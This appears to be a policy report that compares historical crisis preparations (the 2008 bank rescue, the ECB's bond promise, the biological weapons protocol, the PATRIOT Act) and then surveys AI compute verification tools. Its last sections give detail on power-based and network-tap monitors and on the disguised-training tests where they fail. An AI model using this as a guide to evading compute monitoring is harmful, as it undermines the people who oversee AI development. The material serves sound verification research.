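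The Treasury then dropped the purchases it had asked Congress to fund. It would have needed auctions for more than 20,000 mortgage securities, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. Officials decided instead to buy shares in banks, which they could do on standard terms. The final law allowed this because it also covered "any other financial instrument" that the Secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, considered necessary. Officials presented the programme to banks on 13 October, ten days after the law passed.

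The memo probably saved officials some time in September, and it included the option that the Treasury eventually used. However, market participants had been suggesting asset purchases for months, so officials might have reached the same list without it. The lack of an auction system had a clearer effect on the decision than the memo did. Nobody had built one in the spring, and by October there was no time to build one before the banks needed help.

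Waiting for the crisis also did harm. To get the money, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress that the financial system was close to collapse. Swagel believes that this warning, and the sight of Congress struggling to respond, contributed to the fall in spending that followed, though by an unknown amount. Britain, Switzerland and France already had legal powers to put capital into troubled financial firms.

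### A promise that worked without use

In 2012, investors demanded high interest rates to lend to Italy and Spain, partly because they feared that the euro might break up. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised that the bank would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014, *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*). The ECB then announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a programme under which it could buy the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions, but no government activated it during the crisis.

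The announcements reduced yields on two-year Italian and Spanish government bonds by about 2 percentage points, according to Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016). A yield is the annual return investors demand, so a fall of that size would save a government about €2 billion a year on €100 billion of new debt. German and French yields did not change, which suggests the effect was specific to the countries under pressure. The estimate depends on separating the announcements' effect from that of other news, and two of the three researchers worked at the ECB.

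The European Central Bank (ECB) announced Outright Monetary Transactions, its programme for buying government bonds, only after the euro-area debt crisis was well under way. The programme was new, but the ECB could already create euros and trade bonds, so investors could believe its promise before it had bought any bonds under the programme.

A similar promise failed in the US in 2008. That July, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge government-sponsored mortgage companies. He compared this power to a "bazooka" and hoped that having it would make it unnecessary to use it. Congress agreed within weeks, but the companies' shares kept falling. Analysts working for the Treasury then found that both companies looked deeply insolvent, and the government took control of them on 7 September. Although a backstop can calm people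 who fear that others will panic, it cannot recover money that a company has already lost.

AI verification might sometimes deter cheating before anyone has to impose a penalty, much as OMT calmed bond markets without the European Central Bank buying any bonds under it. But confidence in a monitoring system would not make a dangerous model safe, just as the US Treasury's 2008 authority to support Fannie Mae did not make the company solvent.

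### Moral hazard and democratic control

The standard economic objection to backstops is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Bear Stearns' shareholders lost most of their money, but its bondholders did not, which gave lenders to other investment banks a reason to expect similar protection. According to FCIC (2010), the commission that investigated the crisis, Congress had already tried to narrow bank rescues in 1991, and federal interventions between 1970 and 1998 had raised the question of whether the government would rescue large firms that were not banks.

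Governments can reduce moral hazard by making help expensive. The 1908 law taxed emergency notes, and AIG had to give up about 79% of its common stock in return for its loan. Refusing to prepare may not prevent moral hazard, because investors can still expect a rescue. Swagel recalls that foreign investors were not ready for Lehman to fail, even though the government had no prepared way to save it.

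Moral hazard is a more serious objection to some AI governance tools than to others. A promise that taxpayers would cover the damage from an AI disaster could encourage developers to take risks. An instrument that checks what a data centre is doing doesn't cover anyone's losses, but it could still encourage recklessness if leaders put too much trust in it or in an emergency shutdown plan built on it.

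Emergency powers can also escape democratic control. Sastry concludes that Congress intended Section 13(3) to help individuals and ordinary businesses that could not get loans. In 2008, unelected officials used it mainly to support financial firms and markets, on a scale that nobody in 1932 had discussed. Swagel recalls that politicians took some time to realise that the Fed had taken on the risk of $29 billion of Bear Stearns' assets. Menand, a legal scholar, argues that the Fed has taken on tasks it was not built for and that Congress should modernise the law.

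These cases give little support to the claim that legislators can set better limits in calm times than in a panic. Congress attached far more oversight to TARP, which it passed in two weeks, than to the power it had created in 1932. Even so, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking six months later what the Treasury's strategy was. Expiry dates can force legislators to review an old power, but the Aldrich-Vreeland Act nearly expired just before the country needed it.

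Legislatures often restrict a power, or let it lapse, once officials have used it.

| Power | Main emergency use | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich-Vreeland currency | 1914 | Expired in 1915, with the Fed as its replacement |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund guarantees for money market funds | 2008 | Congress banned new ones in October 2008 |
| TARP purchases | 2008 to 2010 | Authority expired in October 2010 |
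| Section 13(3) loans to individual failing firms | 2008 | The Dodd-Frank Act banned them in 2010 |

Alvarez and colleagues worry that these changes leave officials with too few tools for the next crisis. But Dodd-Frank gave the government a new way to close large failing financial firms without rescuing them. It also let the Fed keep lending, with the Treasury's approval, through programmes open to a whole market, which the Fed relied on in 2020. The pattern gives AI policymakers a reason not to assume that a power built for one crisis will be available in the next.

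### Why finance was easier to prepare for

The Fed and the Treasury had money, experienced staff and daily contact with the firms they might have to rescue, so they could turn a new law into a working programme within days. An AI agency that receives emergency powers before it has hired inspectors could not do the same.

Financial officials could also see the crisis in market data. The interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper, a common form of short-term business borrowing, rose from 2.4% on 12 September 2008 to 5.7% five days later. Officials still had to judge how severe the crisis was, but the basic trigger was clearly that sound borrowers could no longer get private funding. AI has no equivalent measure. A dangerous capability might first appear in a company's internal tests, in a stolen copy of a model or in a secret government project, so anyone drafting emergency powers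 for AI has to decide what would activate them and who would have the evidence.

Banks also wanted what the government was offering. In 1914, they hurried to join the associations that distributed emergency currency, and in 2008 Treasury officials set generous terms so that even healthy banks would accept public capital. Emergency powers over AI would more often require a company to stop training or using a valuable model. The company would have a reason to delay, withhold information or go to court, so the agency would need its own access to the evidence before it gave the order.

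## Preparation that failed, misfired or was never used, and what the cases show together

Historians know a great deal about test-ban seismology, mRNA research and emergency lending because these preparations mattered to major events. Studying only such cases would introduce selection bias, so a fair test also has to include preparations that governments refused, adopted too quickly or found useless when the time came.

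### The inspection protocol that the United States refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but gives its members no formal way to check on one another. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the United States blocked negotiations on inspections in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify compliance, but agreed to a technical study as a compromise.

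Government experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) examines 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications to interviewing staff, taking samples and monitoring a site continuously. The experts considered how well each measure could tell banned work from permitted work, what it would require, and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could provide useful information. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that no commercial secrets had been exposed.

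Negotiations on a protocol, a supplementary treaty with inspection rules, began in 1995. By 2001, negotiators had produced a 343-page text full of unresolved alternatives, which the chairman, Tibor Tóth, turned into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, countries would declare the facilities they could most easily divert to weapons work. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and investigate specific accusations (Tucker, *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*).

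On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and ruled out any amended version of it. His statement appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Mahley argued that the negotiators were wrong to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, countries can declare every relevant factory, because only a limited number make the key ingredients and those need recognisable equipment. An undeclared factory is therefore suspicious in itself. In biology, he said, thousands or tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, and the list changes constantly. Countries would declare only some of their sites, inspectors would visit only some of those, and most visits would take place in countries unlikely to cheat. The visits could also expose company secrets and American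 research on defending against germ weapons.

Large AI data centres are more like chemical factories than biology laboratories in this respect, because there are fewer of them and they are harder to hide. The resemblance would weaken if developers could do dangerous work on small clusters of chips.

The US was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol, according to an official quoted by Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" it. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the US decision a huge mistake. Ward, however, believes the talks would have deadlocked even without the US rejection. Russia wanted to define quantities of pathogens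 that a country could hold without suspicion, while Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to weaken export controls, and any of them could block a text that required consensus. No other country openly opposed the protocol in July, but this does not refute Ward, because countries with unmet demands had no need to reject a text that the US had already blocked.

Less than three months later, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The attack did not revive the draft protocol, although the draft was only months old and a focusing event of this kind should help a prepared proposal. At a congressional briefing in November, former officials discussed the rejected inspections in the light of the September 11 attacks (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). Assistant Secretary of State Avis Bohlen said that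 the events had "reinforced our view" that verification was impossible (Roul, *Shaken but not stirred*, 2002). On 7 December, the last day of a conference on the convention, the US proposed abolishing the negotiating group. No other country agreed, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*). Delegates had largely agreed on measures that did not need an inspectorate, such as national criminal laws and better disease surveillance.

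Another opening seemed to appear in September 2025, when President Trump told the United Nations that the US would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged diplomats to respond quickly, before the administration lost interest. But according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the US submitted no working paper to the December meetings, and its officials hardly mentioned verification at an event about the initiative. One proposal before the delegates was to create a new group to develop verification measures, 24 years after an earlier group had produced 218 pages of them. In September 2026, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reported that negotiators had five days left to finish their recommendations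 for a conference in 2027.

The protocol was far more detailed than the partial test ban of 1963 and had nine years of expert work behind it. But it lacked an inspection method that the US trusted and a shared view of what the treaty was for, neither of which better drafting could have supplied.

### Surveillance powers adopted in 45 days

Preparation probably did influence the USA PATRIOT Act, but the result is a warning. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It expanded the government's powers to monitor communications and share what it learned.

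The Department of Justice's *Mobilization Against Terrorism Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001) explained an early version of the bill on 19 September. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published the document and argued in a note that its depth proved the department had kept a "wish list" for some time. That is an inference, since a large legal department can write a lot in the eight days after an attack. There is better evidence from 1996, when the Clinton administration sought several wiretapping powers that Congress left out of an anti-terrorism law. Some of the ideas were also already in use elsewhere, such as "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone and were available to investigators in drug cases.

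Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted Congress to act within days. TIME's *Fortress America More Eyes on You* suggested he had reason to hurry, because people across the political spectrum were starting to object. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) describes how little scrutiny followed. Two days after the attacks, the Senate approved a first set of measures after about 30 minutes of debate. Senate committees held two hearings on the later proposals, and the House and Senate skipped the usual conference to reconcile their bills.

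As a safeguard, Congress set many of the surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them (Congressional Research Service, *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*). One of them, section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed it in 2006, and that year a secret court allowed the government to use it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public learned of this only in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the US. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

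The case also shows that V, the value of the changed decision in the formula p × q × V − C, can be negative. Having proposals ready gave officials more influence over the law when legislators had little time to examine it. Advocates of AI surveillance powers could gain influence in the same way after an AI disaster.

### A copying law built around the wrong machine

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a different way. Digital audio tape recorders could copy music without losing quality, and record companies feared mass copying. Congress passed the Act before the recorders became common in American homes. The Act required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. It also made manufacturers and importers pay a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media, and protected consumers from lawsuits over private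 copying.

The mass copying did come, but on computers, which the Act deliberately excluded. In 1998, Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player for MP3 files. Record companies sued, and in June 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, because the player copied its files from computer hard drives. The file-sharing service Napster started the same month.

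The drafters foresaw the problem about six years early but still regulated the wrong device. AI rules that count training compute but ignore inference run the same risk. A broader definition of the device would have lasted longer, though the computer industry might have fought it and left the record companies with no law.

### Two proposals that governments took up

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 and put four of its own members on it. In March 2020, the commission published more than 80 recommendations for defending the US against cyberattacks. Nine months later, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had hidden malicious code in widely used network software. gabsherm estimates that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years, and credits them with shaping a 2022 law that requires operators of critical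 infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. gabsherm's essay mixes up two Treasury documents in its account of the 2008 bank rescue, so its other claims about influence need some caution.

The hack also explains less of the commission's success than its timing suggests. About 25 of the commission's recommendations were in a defence bill that both chambers passed days before the hack became public. The incident-reporting law took another 15 months, during which a ransomware attack closed a major fuel pipeline and Russia invaded Ukraine. Even then, the responsible agency did not publish draft rules until April 2024. The commission's greatest advantage may have been that some of its members could write its proposals into bills. Outside groups that prepare AI legislation don't have that access, and gabsherm acknowledges that inside relationships produced all three laws the essay discusses.

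The other success concerned HFCs, refrigerants that replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, island states and the three North American governments proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Countries agreed to phase them down at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Chatham House credits the existing US-led draft with speeding up the agreement, and also mentions informal talks where countries could explore positions without committing to them.

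This window opened without a disaster. China and India gradually dropped their opposition, and the final text gave different groups of countries different timetables. The Montreal Protocol already had a fund to help poorer countries and had long been used to phase out similar gases. The draft therefore only had to extend a working system, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have none to extend.

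### Chatham House's three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper from March 2026, is the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from past crises. It uses desk research and expert interviews to compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, which were chosen because they differed in global impact and type of response.

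Chatham House identifies four factors that help a crisis produce effective governance. Leaders have to present the event as a shared threat. Someone whose authority others accept must be able to decide quickly. Governments need existing pathways, such as laws, forums or emergency procedures, to carry out those decisions. The main parties need compatible incentives, or the reforms will not last.

On this account, the response to the financial crisis went relatively well because the crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments later agreed stricter capital rules for banks, although poorer countries had little say in them. The response to COVID-19 went badly because governments disputed the virus's origin, expertise became political, and the World Health Organization was too weak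 to coordinate the response.

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Chatham House credits informal cooperation between companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre for the response, and reports that Britain then centralised how it responds to cyber crises. Little new international governance followed, which Chatham House says was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

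Chatham House recommends off-the-shelf agreements partly on the basis of this comparison. It says they need a scope and main obligations that countries have settled in advance, a modular structure that governments can match to the crisis, and established enforcement bodies ready to carry them out.

The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the paper's own diagnosis, because the US and China would not be deadlocked if they could settle the main obligations of an AI treaty now. Chatham House answers that governments can discuss a draft without agreeing to adopt it, and can leave disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until later. The biological weapons talks are a discouraging precedent, because negotiators spent more than six years on a draft but postponed the disputes that mattered. Kigali is more encouraging, but countries there already agreed on how the underlying treaty should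 work.

### What three cases can prove

Four factors that can each be present or absent combine in 16 ways, and three crises can cover at most three of those combinations. If a response succeeds with all four factors present, nobody can tell from that case alone which ones it needed. Chatham House does not claim to have fully audited the crises, but its statement that the 2008 response succeeded "because it met four conditions simultaneously" is stronger than the comparison supports.

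Hindsight can also affect how a researcher describes each case. The World Health Organization was about 70 years old in 2020 and had international rules for health emergencies, yet Chatham House lists COVID-19 as a crisis with "no institutional foundations". The British cyber centre, which was seven months old when WannaCry struck, counts as a strength. An independent researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry is therefore better evidence that people ignore available protection than that prepared institutions work.

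The paper mentions a stronger case only briefly. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, countries adopted two conventions within five months, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had text to work from as well as a place to meet.

COVID-19 alone shows that a huge, visible, worldwide disaster does not automatically produce strong international rules. But three cases are too few to show how much preparation raises the chance of success. That would require counting all the drafts that, in Chatham House's words, "sit patiently in government offices worldwide", including those that nobody ever used.

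### The historical cases side by side

The last column gives rough judgements about what would have happened without the preparation or, where nothing was ready, with it.

| Case | What was ready, and how early | Opening | What changed | Otherwise, probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | Short draft treaty, 11 months | After the Cuban missile crisis, 1963 | Negotiators agreed a text in ten days | A similar ban, somewhat later |
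| Full test ban | No trusted way to identify underground tests | The same | Underground tests continued | A better chance of a full ban, but still not likely |
| 1996 test ban treaty | Monitoring design, 18 years before talks | End of the Cold War | Text in two and a half years; still not in force | Longer talks |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Spike protein design and mRNA, years | Pandemic, 2020 | First human trial in 66 days | Vaccines months later |
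| RECOVERY trial | Hospital research network, over a decade | Pandemic, 2020 | Useful drug results in 14 weeks | Slower answers and more deaths |
| US reserve vaccine factories | Three sites, eight years | Pandemic, 2020 | Unreliable production | Little difference |
| Pandemic treaty | No draft | Pandemic, 2020 | Agreement in 2025, with an annex unfinished | Faster talks, but the same dispute |
| Emergency currency | Law and printed notes, six years | War in Europe, 1914 | Banks received $386 million in notes | A worse cash shortage |
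| Federal Reserve emergency loans | Legal power, 76 years | Financial crisis, 2008 | Over $700 billion in loans | More failures while Congress debated |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Money and legal power, 74 years | Run on money market funds, 2008 | The run stopped | Unclear, as the Fed also acted |
| Treasury rescue memo | Four options, five months | Lehman's failure, 2008 | $700 billion law, on altered terms | A similar law |
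| European Central Bank's promise | Power to buy bonds, over a decade | Euro crisis, 2012 | Borrowing costs fell | Higher costs, perhaps a break-up |
| Biological weapons protocol | 218-page draft, months | Anthrax letters, 2001 | No inspections | The same |
| PATRIOT Act | Surveillance proposals, partly from the 1990s | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Law in 45 days | A narrower or later law |
| Audio Home Recording Act | Copy controls and royalties, six years | MP3 players, 1998 | The law did not apply | The same |
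| WannaCry | Patch, two months; cyber centre, seven months | Attack in 2017 | British reforms, little abroad | Similar reforms |
| Solarium Commission | Over 80 recommendations, nine months | SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Reporting law in 2022 | A later or weaker law |
| Kigali amendment | Draft amendment, seven years | Diplomatic shift, 2016 | Binding phase-down of HFCs | Agreement some years later |

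Every case in the table had a political opening, which is a sign of selection bias. Preparations for crises that never came leave few records, so the table cannot show how often early work goes unused. The emergency currency law nearly went unused too.

### Conditions for success

There is strong evidence that preparation works only if those who can block a decision are willing to accept the result. The US rejected the biological weapons protocol, and nuclear powers kept testing for decades after seismologists could identify most underground explosions. In both cases, governments had reasons to refuse beyond doubts about the tools.

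The evidence is also strong that early preparation matters most for work that can't be rushed. The years of research behind seismic monitoring and the COVID-19 vaccines could not have been squeezed into a crisis, and the Treasury could not have built an auction system in time in 2008. By contrast, Congress created the Fed's emergency lending power and doctors wrote the RECOVERY protocol in a week or less.

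The evidence for keeping staff and institutions in regular use is fairly strong. British hospitals and the Fed did this, and the American reserve factories did not. But these organisations differed in many other ways, and the British cyber centre had existed for only a few months when it helped coordinate the response to WannaCry.

The evidence that a finished text speeds up agreement is moderate, and applies only when the parties already accept its substance. The partial test ban and Kigali support this, but nobody knows how long either negotiation would have taken without a draft.

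Moderate evidence also favours designs that do not depend on one forecast. The spike protein work applied to a new virus, while the audio law failed when music moved to computers. But broad legal powers carry risks, as section 215 showed, so versatile AI verification methods may need tight legal limits on who may use them and for what.

The evidence that public scrutiny before a crisis leads to better laws is weak. The Solarium Commission published its proposals in advance and the Justice Department did not, but that is a single comparison between very different subjects. Congress added substantial oversight to the 2008 bank rescue during a panic, which is evidence against the claim.

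## How AI verification tools work and what prototypes have shown

Early preparation matters most for tools that take a long time to build. Devices that check what a rival's chips are computing are still at an early stage, and most published tests of them have used a single chip or server.

Each tool checks a different claim and gives the verifier different information.

| Tool | Claim it checks | What the verifier learns | Stage by December 2026 |
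|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and satellite images | Nobody is hiding large numbers of chips | Who owns chips, and where large sites are | In use by researchers, with large gaps |
| Location check | A registered chip is where its owner declared | A rough distance | Test system under way |
| Power and current readings | Chips are doing the declared kind of work | An electrical signal | Tested on single chips |
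| Network taps with recomputation | Recorded work matches the declaration | Fingerprints of the data, then pass or fail | Detailed design, with a one-rack pilot under way |
| Confidential computing and attestation | A genuine chip started approved software | A signed report | On sale, but not secure against a state |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A chip cannot break the agreed rules | That the rules are in force | Design |
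| Proof of erasure | A memory holds nothing from earlier work | Pass or fail | Early engineering |
| AI inspector | The answer to an agreed question about secret material | One answer | Proposal |

### Finding and locating chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

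Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres that Epoch AI had located held 15% of the chips, although it had searched only for large sites.

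Satellites can detect data centres by their cooling equipment, and do so reliably for those above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on the largest training runs than one low enough to cover small runs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models come to need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

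A location check works on chips the verifier already knows about. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The key must stay secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from somewhere else. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, that would require location verification on advanced American chips to prevent smuggling.

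### Reading the power supply

A chip's electricity use gives some indication of what it is computing, which its location does not. Training includes calculations that inference does not, such as working out how each weight contributed to an error, so the two draw power in different patterns.

Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise when a chip was training an AI model. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

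Rahman and Tajdari also wrote 20 families of disguised training and tested the classifier on each one without first training it on that family. Average accuracy stayed above 92%, but on the hardest cases accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

Even a small error rate is a problem when violations are rare. On runs held back for testing, this classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If it had the same error rates in use, and one job in 1,000 was hidden training, it would raise about 32 alarms for every 1,000 jobs, and about 31 would be false. A verifier could use such a classifier to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but an alarm alone would not be enough to accuse anyone.

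The operator of a data centre also controls the software that reports these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by using a separate probe, which a verifier could own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip, which the British engineering firm Amodo Design had set up for such research. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, and they recorded 1,610 samples of five seconds each.

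Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not encountered before. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier that had learned only the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the moment when the weights change raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

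Classifiers like these learn from the disguises that researchers have thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a monitor only on the declared work, again using a single H200. The monitor raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling that work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. On the test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

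The monitor missed none of the 188 attempts, so its true miss rate is probably below about 2%, but only for attempts of the same kind. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms that often, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour unless software combined the readings. The AI model in the experiment was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights.

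The monitor needs a reliable recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out one kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, which alert the verifier to the problem. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Kimpson found that testing the monitor on a job known to be training exposes some of these silent failures but not all.

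### Why a power meter cannot count computations

Recognising what kind of work a chip did is easier than measuring how much it did. A meter records energy, but the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much work this variation could hide.

Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Let r₁ and r₂ be the lowest and highest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and c the lowest possible cost of a hidden one. If the power used for cooling and idling is known exactly, the energy reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to this share of capacity:

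h × (r₂ − r₁) / c.

For example, suppose the declared work takes up half the machine and could use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses at least 1.0. The verifier then cannot rule out hidden work equal to 20% of the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and idling raises this figure. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

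Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading alone could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do at its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. This is a cautious upper bound that a real cheat might not reach, but they also measured a case that hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The bound fell to 0.059 when they gave the verifier more help, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions.

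These results are consistent with the high detection rates in the other studies, because a probe that takes thousands or millions of readings a second picks up patterns that disappear from a total energy figure. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. A sensor precise enough to detect cheating might also reveal the operator's secrets, so both sides would have to agree on where its data go.

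### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

Recomputation gives much more specific evidence than power readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed published design for collecting that evidence. The design places network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, on every connection between a data centre and the outside world.

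1. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. It sends the hash to the verifier, who cannot work out the data from it.
2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the operator has changed anything, the hashes will no longer match.
4. The data go to a separate, sealed facility, where computers re-run the work and compare the results. The verifier learns whether they matched but does not get the data.

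Because each side might suspect the other of tampering with the tap, the design uses passive optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light. These give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it consists only of hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other has made. The device also removes details, such as exact timing, that could carry hidden messages in either direction. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the research group MIRI, also separates collecting evidence from judging it. It proposes using network taps by default and doing the re-running on computers with no outside connection.

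Taps at the edge of a data centre do not record what its chips send to one another. A hidden job could still run inside, but its results could not leave by cable without creating a record. Guards or cameras would have to ensure that nobody carried the results out or added another connection. The design by Cankaya and colleagues also focuses on data centres that answer requests from outside customers. Checking a company's internal research would probably require taps between the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analysing that traffic as an unsolved problem.

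### Matching results that are never quite the same

Re-running an AI job doesn't always produce the same output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and gave 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical results would therefore accuse honest operators.

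*DiFR* offers a way to allow for this. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and the software usually adds some randomness before choosing. In the method that most software uses, it draws a random number gᵢ for each token, multiplies it by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

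If the operator declares the seed used to generate the random numbers, the verifier can reproduce them all. Any remaining difference must then come from rounding or from a change in the model or its settings. The verifier measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the highest total. This gap is zero when the operator and verifier get the same token, small after a rounding error, and often large if the operator used a different model. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares it with results from machines that correctly run the declared model.

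In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself after 300 tokens, and a variant that compares the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. The method had more difficulty detecting small changes in settings when the honest machines used different types of chip, because their results already varied more. Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference. Re-running training would also require the training data, the code and the model's weights at the start of each segment. Small rounding differences can also build up over many training steps.

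Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as producing them in order. By contrast, zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, remain extremely slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a fairly small model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 61 days.

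### What a 0.5% sample can catch

Suppose the verifier re-runs each recorded segment of work with probability 0.5%, and n segments break the rules. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

The verifier has about a 99.3% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 violating segments, but only about a 39% chance if there are 100. The chance reaches 95% at 598 segments, and the first catch comes at the 200th on average. An operator running 100 violating segments a day would therefore be caught after about two days on average.

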